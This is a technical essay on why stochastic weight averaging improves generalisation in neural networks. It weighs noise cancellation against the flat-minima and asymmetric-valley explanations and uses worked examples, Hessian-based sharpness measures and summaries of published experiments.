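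To explain why SGD would avoid the middle, Izmailov and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei. Under strong simplifying assumptions, SGD at a constant learning rate draws its iterates from a Gaussian distribution centred on the minimum. In many dimensions, nearly all of a Gaussian's probability lies in a thin shell around its centre. If each of a million weights varies independently around its central value with a standard deviation of 0.01, an iterate's distance from the centre is about 10, give or take 0.007. SGD will practically never come within a distance of 5, but the mean of 25 independent iterates is only about 2 from the centre.

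This is good evidence that SGD stays at the periphery and that averaging moves inwards. But random noise around a minimum in many dimensions is enough to produce the same pattern. Three noisy iterates in an ordinary quadratic bowl would also appear on its slopes, with lower loss between them.

### How fast the loss rises around each solution

To compare widths, Izmailov and colleagues moved away from the SWA solution along ten random directions, recording the training loss and test error at each distance. They did the same from the solution found by conventional SGD with a decaying learning rate. The loss and error curves were both considerably wider around the SWA solution, meaning they had to move much further from it to raise the error by a given amount.

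(The text describing this experiment says that the SGD solution has a test error 1.5 points *lower*. That must be a slip, because the paper's results table and figures both show a higher error for SGD.)

An exactly quadratic valley could not produce this difference. Its curvature is the same everywhere, and the effect of the slope at an off-centre point cancels out over random directions, so the loss rises on average as fast from the edge as from the middle. The valley must therefore have another shape, perhaps with a flat floor and steep walls. The rays are evidence that the loss surface differs around the two solutions, though they come from a single architecture and only ten directions.

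The plotted training loss includes the L2 penalty on large weights. This penalty does not explain the difference in width, because a random step of a given length adds almost the same penalty from either starting point.

### The line between the two solutions

Moving from the SGD solution in any of the ten random directions increased the test error. Moving to the SWA solution must decrease it, because SWA has the lower error. Izmailov and colleagues therefore also plotted the training loss and test error along the straight line through both solutions, for ResNet-164 and VGG-16.

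On this line the training loss has a wide, flat stretch. The SWA solution lies well inside it, and the SGD solution lies near one end, just before the loss rises steeply. SGD has a slightly lower training loss, but the test error is lowest at a point nearer SWA. The loss is also lopsided around the flat stretch, and later researchers developed this asymmetry into a separate explanation.

These plots are the main evidence for the train-test shift, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Some gap between the training and test minima was bound to appear, because the line joins a network with lower training loss to one with lower test error. The plots also compare training loss with test error, and these could have different minima even on the same data. The plots do show that the point of lowest training loss is a poor choice for test error along this line. They can't show how large the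 shift is in other directions, or that it explains SWA's lower test error.

There is no barrier between the SWA and SGD solutions, and Izmailov and colleagues place them in the same basin. They use "optima" in their title to mean the points where training procedures end up. SWA's training loss is often slightly higher than SGD's, which suggests that the SWA solution is not a local minimum. They are therefore comparing two points in one basin, whereas most research on flatness compares minima from separate training runs.

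### What the measures of flatness can miss

Four measures of flatness are common in this literature.

| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random rays | Rise in loss at a given distance along random directions | A small number of very steep directions |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Curvature in the steepest direction | All other directions, and anything beyond the immediate neighbourhood |
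| Hessian trace | Sum of the curvatures in all directions | Whether a few directions or many account for the total, and anything beyond the immediate neighbourhood |
| Worst loss in a ball | Largest rise in loss within a given distance | Whether bad directions are rare or common |

If a network has a million weights and a curvature of 0.01 in every direction, the trace is 10,000. The average curvature along random rays is the trace divided by the number of weights, which is 0.01. Raising the curvature in one direction to 10,000 doubles the trace and this average, but multiplies the largest eigenvalue by a million.

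At a minimum, the worst rise in loss within a small distance $\epsilon$ is about $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\epsilon^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) points out that away from a minimum, the rise is about $\epsilon$ times the length of the gradient. There, the measure mainly reflects the slope and depends little on the curvature. This is a problem for averaged networks, which may not be at a minimum.

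### Why flatness might matter

In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that flat minima generalise better, meaning that they do better on new data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues revived the idea in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) to explain why training with large batches often gives worse networks.

Two arguments suggest that flat minima generalise better. First, the shift between training and test loss adds less test loss in a wide valley than in a narrow one. Second, rounding the weights raises the loss only slightly in a flat valley, so the network can be written down in fewer bits, and in the theory of minimum description length, models that take fewer bits generalise better. With a hundredth of the curvature, the rounding errors can be ten times larger for the same increase in loss, which saves about 3.3 bits per weight.

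Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training set. To measure sharpness, they let each weight $w_i$ move by up to $\epsilon(|w_i|+1)$, searched this box for the highest loss, and reported the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss. For a VGG-style network on CIFAR-10, both batch sizes gave 99.99% training accuracy. Test accuracy was 89.24% with small batches and 87.26% with large ones. Sharpness at $\epsilon = 0.001$ was 8.7 with small batches and 925 with large ones.

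Keskar and colleagues suggest that the noise in small batches keeps pushing the weights out of narrow basins until they reach a wide one. To test this, they saved the network after each of 100 epochs of small-batch training, then continued training from every saved network with large batches. Large-batch training still ended at sharp solutions with poor test accuracy when it started from the early networks, but it ended at flatter and more accurate solutions when it started from late enough ones.

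But their paper also has evidence against flatness as the cause. When trained with flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the images, the VGG-style network reached 90.26% with large batches and 89.82% with small ones. The large-batch solution still had a sharpness of 469, more than fifty times that of the small-batch network trained without these copies. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, also cites experiments in which large batches did worse because they made fewer weight updates, and the disadvantage disappeared when the number of updates was adapted.

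Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around large-batch solutions rises steeply only in a small subspace, perhaps 5% of the whole space, and is fairly flat in most other directions. Random rays are bad at detecting this kind of sharpness, which matters when they are used to measure the width of SWA. Izmailov and colleagues found that small-batch solutions have steep directions too. One is along the line from SWA through SGD, and none of the ten random rays would have revealed it.

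### Making any minimum sharp

A more basic objection is that flatness depends on which weights are used to represent the network's function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) considers networks with rectified linear units, which pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights going into such a layer by a positive number $a$ multiplies its outputs by $a$, and dividing the next layer's weights by $a$ undoes the change. The network still computes the same function, so it does equally well on new data, but it is at a different point in weight space.

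A network with two weights is enough to see the effect on flatness. Let the output be $w_1w_2$ for the only training input, let the right answer be 1, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. Every positive pair with $w_1w_2=1$ fits perfectly and is the same network. At such a point the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1\\ 1 & w_1^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $w_1^2+w_2^2$ and 0.

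| Weights | Largest eigenvalue and trace | Worst loss within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,\ 1)$ | 2 | 0.011 |
| $(0.1,\ 10)$ | 100.01 | 0.5 |

More generally, Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum of such a network with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace are arbitrarily large. They also show that shrinking one layer enough can make the worst loss in a ball around the minimum high, because the ball then includes a network with all that layer's weights at zero, whose output is constant.

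Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original measure, the size of the connected region in which the loss stays nearly constant, also fails, because it makes all minima equally flat. Dinh and colleagues show that this region has infinite volume at every minimum. In the example, the region is a strip along the curve $w_1w_2=1$ that gets thinner as it extends but has infinite area.

This refutes any claim that sharp minima *must* generalise badly, but not the weaker claim that, among the minima SGD finds, the flatter ones tend to generalise better. Dinh and colleagues accept that earlier experiments had found such a tendency.

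Training is unlikely to produce the extreme rescalings in the proofs, but a milder version of the problem is more plausible for SWA. If batch normalisation follows a layer, doubling the layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged but halves the effect of a step of fixed length, so a solution with larger weights looks wider. ResNet-164 has batch normalisation, and Izmailov and colleagues used steps of the same length from both solutions. Averaging tends to shrink the weights, which would make SWA look narrower, but the two solutions also came from different learning rates, which can change the size of the weights.

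The usual remedy is adaptive sharpness, which measures sharpness when each weight is moved in proportion to its size. In the two-weight example, this means multiplying row $i$ and column $i$ of the Hessian by $|w_i|$. Every entry is then 1 at both points in the table, and the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both. The objection doesn't apply to this measure, so it is reasonable to use it to test whether flatness correlates with better results.

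### Do flatter networks do better on new data?

In 2023 the answer seemed to be no, at least outside small image classifiers. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on several sets of trained networks:

- **ImageNet:** for 56 vision transformers with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative.
- **Fine-tuned CLIP:** for 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, sharpness did not predict the error on ImageNet. On unusual images, such as sketches, the *flatter* networks consistently did worse.
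- **Fine-tuned BERT:** for 50 versions of this language model that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never rose above 0.04, although on one test the error ranged from 45% to 95%.

They also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same kind of data augmentation, flatter networks had lower test errors, but this relationship mostly disappeared across different kinds of augmentation. Sharpness correlated more consistently with the learning rate than with test error, so it could seem to predict test error wherever a high learning rate helped.

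Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that the intuition about shifted loss surfaces needs rethinking. They give a simple case where we can work out which sharpness measure is right. In a linear model whose coefficients are products of pairs of weights, a suitably scaled average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute coefficients, while the worst-case version is the largest of them. The kind of flatness that helps depends on the data. A small sum is a good sign if the true coefficients are mostly zero, but a small maximum is a better sign if they are all of similar size.

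Later experiments also found that the link between flatness and generalisation depends on how the networks were trained. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared image classifiers trained with and without weight decay, data augmentation or sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which seeks flatness directly. It used sharpness measures that rescaling between layers does not affect. The regularised networks often ended up in sharper minima and still did better on new data. Flatter minima had smaller gaps between training and test performance among the unregularised networks, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. In small artificial problems, a tighter boundary between two classes raised the sharpness even when the network classified every new example correctly.

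Some evidence that flatness matters goes beyond correlation. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe a 2025 study of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. When the researchers prevented the network from becoming flatter, as measured by relative flatness, they hindered its progress beyond memorisation. So flatness may be necessary for generalisation in some cases, even though it is a poor guide overall.

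The most favourable recent results come from combining sharpness with a second quantity. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the sharpness and complexity of many image classifiers. Among pairs in which one network was lower on both, they counted how often that network still had the larger generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss). This would happen about half the time if the two measures did not help predict the gap.

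The results depended heavily on how far from the solution sharpness was measured. For a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, with the size of the weights as the measure of complexity, the Hessian trace gave the wrong order for 49.5% of pairs. Perturbing each weight by a random amount, typically about half its own size, gave the wrong order for only 3.4%. Using the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace made much less difference. This lends some support to the approach of Izmailov and colleagues, who also measured the loss at a distance, along random rays, instead of using the Hessian at a single point.

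The choice of complexity measure mattered too. When Cheng and colleagues pooled four architectures, combining large perturbations with the size of the weights still put about 30% of pairs in the wrong order. Using the size of the network's outputs instead reduced this to about 2%. Even the plain Hessian trace then got only 4.1% wrong, so much of the success probably comes from the outputs rather than from flatness. For a Wide ResNet without batch normalisation, the same combination still got about 30% of pairs wrong.

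Some of the disagreement with the 2023 results may arise because the researchers were predicting different things. Andriushchenko and colleagues concentrated on test error, and Cheng and colleagues on the generalisation gap, which can be small just because the training loss is high. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only networks with a low training loss. All these studies compare separately trained networks, often with different settings. Their results make it risky to infer that SWA does better *because* its solution is wider, but they do not directly test two points in the same basin.

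### Does SGD seek flat regions at all?

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) splits the popular account of flatness into two claims: flat minima generalise better, and gradient descent tends to find them because they take up more volume. The paper objects that this account leaves out the role of data, since deep learning works well only with large datasets.

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, test the second part in a model that they can solve exactly. It is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, and it learns from labels with random errors. Infinitely many settings of the weights fit equally well, and some are arbitrarily sharp. For small learning rates $\eta$, earlier work had found that SGD behaves as if it were minimising

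$$L(w)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g_B(w)\|^2,$$

where $g_B$ is the gradient on a random batch. Among equally good solutions, SGD therefore prefers those where the batch gradients fluctuate least.

The solution with the lowest fluctuation is not always the flattest. For a network with several outputs, let $s_j$ be the mean squared sensitivity of output $j$ to the weights. Near a good solution with squared-error loss, the Hessian trace is roughly $\sum_j s_j$. If the label errors are independent across outputs and have variance $\sigma_j^2$, the fluctuation is $\sum_j \sigma_j^2 s_j$. When all the variances are equal, minimising one sum also minimises the other, so SGD finds the flattest solution. When they differ, an output with very little label noise can be highly sensitive while adding almost nothing to the fluctuation, so SGD can settle at a sharper solution.

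The effect can be large. One example is a very deep network with two inputs and two outputs that learns to copy its input. If label errors are typically 10 times larger for one output than for the other, the formula of Xu and colleagues makes the SGD solution about 3 times as sharp as the flattest one. If they are 100 times larger, the SGD solution is about 26 times as sharp. Experiments with ordinary nonlinear networks, including a transformer, also gave sharper solutions when label noise was more uneven. When Xu and colleagues switched a linear network from SGD to exact gradients partway through training, the sharpening stopped, which is good evidence that batch noise caused it.

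They suggest that language models may be a natural example, because some words are much easier to predict than others. However, their theory covers only small learning rates, and they leave open whether large ones would suppress the sharpening. SWA uses a high rate, so the result does not directly apply to it. The argument for SWA requires SGD to stay near the edge of a good region, so that averaging can reach a wider part that SGD does not reach by itself. It does not require SGD to move toward flatter regions.

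## Where the two explanations coincide and where they differ

Even in an ordinary quadratic basin, SGD does not reach the middle by itself, and the statistical explanation fully applies. In such a basin, the two explanations imply the same thing about the weights. They can differ only if the basin has another shape.

### In a quadratic basin, nearer the centre means less noise

The Gaussian picture of SGD's iterates comes from Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. Their assumptions are that the gradient noise is Gaussian, that its covariance $\Sigma$ is the same throughout the region, that the steps are small enough to treat the path as continuous, and that the loss is quadratic and curves upwards in every direction. At a constant learning rate, the covariance $V$ of the iterates then satisfies

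$$HV + VH = \alpha\Sigma,$$

which for one weight is the earlier stationary variance at a small learning rate. Mandt and colleagues checked this on linear and logistic regressions with 3 to 11 input features, and the predicted covariance matched the measured one very well. These models are far simpler than a neural network. The quadratic model is still in use, though. *Training for the Model You Return* (2026) starts from it to derive an optimiser for language models whose weights will be averaged.

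Nearly all of this Gaussian lies in a thin ellipsoidal shell around the minimum. Granziol and colleagues prove that the shell's radius grows as the square root of the number of weights, $P$, while its thickness does not grow. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, $V$ is $\tfrac12\alpha\sigma^2H^{-1}$, so the shell is longest in the flattest directions and follows a contour of the loss. Every iterate then has nearly the same excess loss, about $P\alpha\sigma^2/4$, and this contour is the edge in the geometric explanation.

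*Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate* (Sandler, Zhmoginov et al., 2023) uses this picture to explain averaging. Two iterates from well-separated points in a run lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the minimum. Their midpoint is therefore at $1/\sqrt2$ of their distance from the minimum and has half their excess loss. Halving the learning rate $\alpha$ would have the same effect, because the distance is proportional to $\sqrt\alpha$.

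They also looked for the shell in a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, using two runs that shared their early training and then used different batches. The distance from one run's iterates to the other's final weights fell steadily and then levelled off. This is consistent with both runs ending up on the same shell, but any two runs that settle around a common centre would show the same pattern, whatever the shape of the basin.

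For any set of iterates in a quadratic basin,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(w_i) - L(\bar w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w_i-\bar w)^\top H\,(w_i-\bar w).$$

The left-hand side is the gain from averaging. The right-hand side is the spread of the iterates, with each direction weighted by its curvature. Noise cancelling out and the move from the shell to its interior are two descriptions of the same gain from averaging.

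The weighting by curvature matters when judging how central a network is. In the earlier example with one steep and one flat direction, averaging 1,000 iterates reduces the typical distance to the minimum by only about 15% but removes 63% of the excess loss. Almost all of the remaining distance is in the flat direction, where it adds little to the loss.

The curvature of a quadratic basin is the same everywhere, so the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace are identical at the average and at every iterate. The largest rise in loss within a small ball is lower around the average, but only because the slope is smaller there. For example, with one weight and a curvature of 1, moving up to 0.1 from a point one unit away from the minimum can raise the loss by 0.105, while moving the same distance from the minimum can raise it by 0.005.

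### What random rays can detect

Izmailov and colleagues argue that from a more central point one has to move further to raise the loss by a given amount, "in virtually any direction". This is easy to believe from a two-dimensional drawing, but it is wrong for a quadratic basin with many dimensions. If $g$ is the gradient at the starting point $w_0$, then moving a distance $t$ along a unit direction $d$ raises the loss by

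$$L(w_0+td)-L(w_0) = t\,g^\top d + \tfrac12 t^2\,d^\top H d.$$

The first term averages to zero over random directions, because $d$ and $-d$ are equally likely. The second averages to $t^2\operatorname{tr}(H)/(2P)$, which does not depend on $w_0$.

If the loss has curvature 1 in a million directions and the starting point is at the edge, 10 units from the minimum, the slope at the start of a random ray is typically about 0.01. Over 10 units, that slope changes the loss by about 0.1, while the curvature adds 50. Ten rays from the edge would therefore look almost exactly like ten rays from the minimum.

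Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, find that random slices of a loss surface show, on average, only its mean curvature. In one of their examples, a saddle has 100 more directions that curve upwards than downwards, and random slices through it often look like a minimum. They use this result about mean curvature to estimate the trace of the Hessian by fitting parabolas to random rays.

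In the 2018 experiment, the loss rose more slowly along rays from the SWA solution than from the SGD solution. This could therefore be either because the mean curvature is lower around the SWA solution, in which case the basin is not quadratic, or because steps of the same length change the two networks by different amounts.

### Networks that look wider because their weights are larger

The size of weights followed by batch normalisation does not affect the output, so $L(cw)=L(w)$ for any positive $c$, and therefore

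$$L(cw+td) = L\!\left(w+\tfrac{t}{c}\,d\right).$$

When weights are scale-invariant, meaning that rescaling them leaves the loss unchanged, doubling them doubles the width of the basin in every direction and divides every eigenvalue of their Hessian by four. This can considerably reduce the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian. In the experiments of *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), scale-invariant weights accounted for nearly all of that eigenvalue from the middle of training onwards.

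Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, show how misleading this can be. They trained a nine-layer VGG network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, using batches of 128 and of 8,192 images, and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp, as in Keskar and colleagues' experiments. Adding weight decay reversed which one looked wider, but small batches gave better test accuracy both times. Small batches also mean more updates per epoch, so weight decay shrank the small-batch network's weights further, which made its solution look sharper.

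For SWA and conventional SGD, a difference in the size of the weights could come from their learning rates. According to earlier work reviewed in *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), weight decay brings the length of such weights to a stable value, and a sudden change in the learning rate can upset this balance. A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. The gradient is at right angles to the weights, so each step adds about $\alpha^2G^2/\lVert w\rVert^2$ to their squared length, where $G$ is the typical length of the gradient when the weights have length one. Weight decay of strength $\rho$ removes about $2\alpha\rho\lVert w\rVert^2$. The two balance when

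$$\lVert w\rVert^4 = \frac{\alpha G^2}{2\rho}.$$

For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, SWA's learning rate was 50 times the baseline's final rate. If both had reached their balance with the same $G$, the weights at the higher rate would be about 2.7 times as long, and the rays 2.7 times as wide. The artefact could therefore favour SWA, though the real difference is probably much smaller, since weights approach the balance very slowly at a low learning rate and averaging itself shortens them.

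Li and colleagues propose a remedy called filter normalisation. A filter is the set of weights that produces one channel of a layer's output. Before taking a step in a random direction, they rescale each filter of that direction to the length of the matching filter in the network. With this change, the solutions in their VGG experiment differed much less in width, and the wider ones now had lower test errors.

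Another remedy is to scale the weights to a fixed length before measuring sharpness. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (2022) calls this measure spherical sharpness. The paper trained a VGG-11, modified so that the scale of its weights had no effect on its output, on CIFAR-10 with exact gradients and weight decay. The network's spherical sharpness kept falling while its test accuracy kept rising. Some differences in flatness are therefore real and not just effects of weight scale. Noise cancellation played no part in this improvement because exact gradients have no batch noise.

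### When noise, loss and curvature fall together

Now suppose the curvature varies, as it does for a single weight with training loss $L(w)=w^4$ and curvature $12w^2$. Iterates at $+1$ and $-1$ each have a loss of 1 and a curvature of 12. Averaging them cancels the noise and gives a weight of 0, where the loss and the curvature are both zero.

Averaging more iterates does not help separate these effects. Suppose the loss is $x^4$ and each of $n$ iterates is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Their mean has variance $1/n$, and the loss at that mean has expected curvature $12/n$ and expected value $3/n^2-2/n^3$. All three fall as $n$ grows. If test error also fell, it would correlate with all three, and we could not tell from the correlations which one mattered.

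A shift between training and test loss distinguishes the two explanations. The table compares $w^4$ with the parabola $w^2$, which also has a loss of 1 at both iterates. In the shifted columns, the test loss is the training loss moved 0.5 to the right.

| Test loss | $w^2$, no shift | $w^2$, shifted | $w^4$, no shift | $w^4$, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the two iterates | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 2.56 |
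| At their average | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Gain from averaging | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.50 |

With the parabola, the shift raises the mean loss of the iterates and the loss of their average by the same 0.25, so the gain from averaging does not change. This follows from the identity for quadratic basins, whose right-hand side does not depend on the position of the minimum. A train-test shift is therefore no reason to prefer the centre unless the curvature also varies. The curvature of $w^4$ does vary, and the shift raises the gain from 1 to 2.5. The additional 1.5, which only the geometric explanation accounts for, is half the difference in curvature between the iterates and the average, times the square of the shift.

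In the more extreme case of a basin with a level floor and steep walls, averaging iterates from across the floor still reduces their variance but does not lower the training loss, so the whole benefit must come from the shift. Izmailov and colleagues also need something like this floor for their claim that conventional SGD with a decaying learning rate ends up on the periphery. In a quadratic basin, the shell shrinks as the learning rate falls and SGD ends near the centre, whereas on a level floor nothing pulls SGD inwards.

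Even within the flat bottom of a loss basin, averaging the weights reaches the middle because random displacements cancel. Both explanations include this cancellation, but they differ on why the middle performs better on new data.

### Tests on which the explanations can disagree

Lakshmanan still considers the effect of averaging on generalisation an open question. Several experiments could help answer it, but most are easy to set up in a way that gives inconclusive results.

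One way to tell the two explanations apart is to compare the training loss of the averaged weights with that of a run whose learning rate has fully decayed. Cancelling batch noise alone should not give the average both a higher training loss and a lower test error than that run. This prediction is less firm if noise is defined as deviation from the true loss, as it is by Granziol and colleagues. Comparing the average with the individual iterates doesn't help, because under either explanation the average should have a lower training loss wherever the basin is convex.

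Training on fresh data removes the train-test gap. In the example above, that would eliminate the 1.5 due to the shift and leave the 1 due to noise. If averaging still helps on fresh data, that is good evidence that noise reduction is enough to make it useful, but it doesn't rule out a further gain from wider optima when a network sees the same examples many times.

The results of averaging after learning rate decay depend on which iterates are averaged. Iterates from the end of a decayed run are close together, so neither explanation predicts much benefit from averaging them. The small gains that Ajroldi and colleagues found in runs with decay could come from noise left over in flat directions. A more informative test is to average iterates collected at a high learning rate and compare the result with a decayed run on the same amount of data.

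Comparing SWA with an equally flat network found by other means is harder, because researchers first have to agree on what counts as equally flat. Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, found SAM slightly flatter than SWA for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, with a largest eigenvalue of 237 against 265. *SWAD* (2021), a study of how well networks perform on unfamiliar kinds of data, reports the opposite ranking. Granziol and colleagues doubt that flatness is the right quantity to compare, partly because adaptive methods in their experiments found very sharp minima that generalised well.

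Both views also predict that averaging works better when the iterates differ from each other. In the variance account, errors that the iterates share do not cancel, and in the wide-optima account, the average of points on one side of a region stays on that side. Diversity would also help under a third explanation from Izmailov and colleagues, that averaging the weights of nearby networks is almost the same as averaging their predictions. They tested this with a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100 and a cyclical learning rate. Consecutive networks gave the same label for at most 87.33% of the test images, while the network with averaged weights agreed with the averaged predictions on 95.26%.

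| Test | Statistical explanation | Geometric explanation | How firm the predictions are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss of the average, compared with a fully decayed run | About equal after a long average | May be higher, with lower test error | Fairly firm for the statistical view if noise means batch noise; the geometric view allows either result |
| Gain when there is no train-test gap | Remains | The part due to the shift disappears | Firm for both |
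| High-rate average compared with a fully decayed run | Little or no advantage | Clear advantage, because the decayed run stops near the edge | Fairly firm if the decay is long enough; the geometric prediction needs a nearly level floor |
| Equally flat network found without averaging | May do worse if its weights are still noisy | Should do about as well | Weak, because the measures of flatness disagree |
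| More diverse iterates in the same basin | Larger gain until their errors are independent, then no more | Larger gain as they surround the centre more evenly | Firm that diversity helps, but weak as a way to tell the views apart |

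## Lopsided basins: when the average is deliberately off the minimum

In a symmetric basin such as $w^4$, averaging enough iterates leads to the training minimum, so cancelling noise and moving to the centre give the same weights. In a basin with one steep side and one gentle side, the average stays some way from the minimum however many iterates it includes. He, Huang and Yuan (2019), in *Asymmetric Valleys*, argue that this displacement explains why SWA does better on new data. Noise removal can't account for such a benefit, since weights free of batch noise would be at the minimum.

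### Why the gentle side is safer

He and colleagues start from a trained network and move both ways along a straight line. They call the line's direction asymmetric if, at all distances between some $a$ and $b$, the loss rises with a slope below $p$ on one side and above $cp$ on the other, with $c > 1$. An asymmetric valley is a solution with at least one such direction. The definition leaves out distances below $a$ because a smooth loss is level at its minimum and its slope cannot jump there. In one direction from a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10, the slope between distances 0.6 and 2 was below 0.03 on the gentle side and above 0.45 on the steep side.

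He and colleagues looked for asymmetric directions in five architectures on four image datasets, with five runs of each, and always found some with $c$ above 2. These directions are not typical, though. The search used random vectors with no negative entries, and an earlier version of the paper notes that random vectors with entries of both signs are usually not asymmetric.

To see why the gentle side might be better, suppose a network has one weight and its training loss is $w$ to the right of zero and $-5w$ to the left. The test loss has the same shape, but is shifted by 1 to the right or left with equal probability.

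| Weight | Training loss | Test loss if shifted right | Test loss if shifted left | Expected test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Moving from 0 to 1 raises the training loss from 0 to 1 but lowers the expected test loss from 3 to 1. The test loss rises by 1 if it is shifted left and falls by 5 if it is shifted right. Moving past 1 raises the expected test loss again, and at 3 it is as high as it was at 0.

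The first theorem of He and colleagues extends this to $k$ perpendicular asymmetric directions. Moving a distance $l_i$ towards the gentle side of each lowers the expected test loss by at least

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tfrac12(c_i-1)\,p_i\,l_i \;-\; 2k\xi,$$

where $\xi$ bounds the mismatch that remains between the two losses after the shift. In the example $\xi$ is zero, and the formula gives exactly the gain of 2. The move must be short enough to stay on the steep slope if the shift goes one way and on the gentle slope if it goes the other. The theorem as printed requires only that $l_i$ respect the looser of these two limits, but the proof uses both, and the last row of the table shows why it has to.

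### How far to trust the random shift

The theorem's expectation is over the training sets that someone might have collected. For any actual training set the shift is fixed, so moving along a single direction could help or hurt. With 100 directions like the one in the example, and independent shifts, the total gain would average 200 with a standard deviation of 30, and would be very unlikely to be negative. The argument therefore applies to one network on one dataset only if there are many asymmetric directions.

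The argument also assumes that shifts are equally likely in either direction. He et al. concede in a footnote that the average shift may not be zero, and there is good reason to doubt that it is. A classifier that already gets nearly every training image right can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, but this raises its test loss on the images it gets wrong. The test minimum therefore probably lies on the less confident side. A systematic shift like this would make one side better even in a perfectly symmetric valley.

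The evidence that a shift exists is fairly good. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, He and colleagues plotted the training and test losses along a random asymmetric direction, with their minima set to the same height. Sliding the test curve sideways by 0.4 reduced the largest gap between the curves from 0.22 to 0.03. For a DenseNet-100 on CIFAR-100, a shift of 1 reduced the gap from 0.44 to 0.12. These results are better evidence than the 2018 plot of the line from SWA to SGD, because the endpoints of that line were bound to suggest some shift. But they don't show that shifts are equally common in both directions.

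The measured shifts are also rather small for the theorem, which requires them to be at least $a$. The asymmetric ranges reported for the same networks and datasets begin at 0.6 for the ResNet-110 and at 2.5 for the DenseNet-100. The shifts and ranges may not have been measured along the same directions, but on the published figures the theorem does not strictly apply.

A smooth version of the argument does cover small shifts. As in the $w^4$ example, a shift of $\pm\delta$ adds about half the curvature times $\delta^2$ to the expected test loss, so moving slightly towards lower curvature reduces that loss. But the best distance to move is proportional to $\delta^2$, so halving the shift quarters this distance.

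### Why SGD's average lands there

SGD spends more time on the gentle side because it takes smaller steps there. In the example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no noise, a weight at −0.05 is on the steep side, and one step takes it to 0.45. Five steps of 0.1 then bring it back to −0.05, and the cycle repeats. Five of every six iterates are on the gentle side, and the average of all six is 0.2.

The second theorem of He and colleagues proves this for one weight with noisy gradients. It assumes that the slopes on both sides stay within fixed bounds, that the steep side is much steeper, and that the noise never exceeds the upper bound on the gentle slope. The expected average over one such cycle then lies on the gentle side.

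This sets the direction of the displacement but doesn't ensure that its size is useful. In the example, the average's position equals twice the learning rate. A rate of 0.5 puts it at 1, where the expected test loss is lowest, but a rate of 1.5 puts it at 3, where the expected test loss is no better than at the training minimum. SGD uses only the training data, which doesn't reveal the size of the train-test shift, so a good rate has to be found by tuning.

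The second theorem also assumes a sharp corner at the minimum, which the definition of an asymmetric direction was designed to avoid. For smooth losses there is an earlier result. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent*, start from the fact that once SGD has settled, the gradient averaged over its iterates must be zero, or the weights would still be drifting. On a quadratic loss the gradient is linear, so the average is exactly at the minimum. On other strongly convex losses it is displaced. For one weight with curvature $\lambda$ at the minimum, the displacement is about

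$$-\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{4\lambda^2}\,L'''(w^*).$$

The third derivative $L'''$ is the rate at which the curvature changes. If the curvature decreases to the right, $L'''$ is negative and the average lies to the right of the minimum, on the side where the loss rises more slowly. (The formula in the preprint lacks a factor of −½ and would put the average on the steeper side.) Halving the learning rate halves the average's distance from the minimum, but reduces the typical distance of a single iterate only by a factor of about 1.4.

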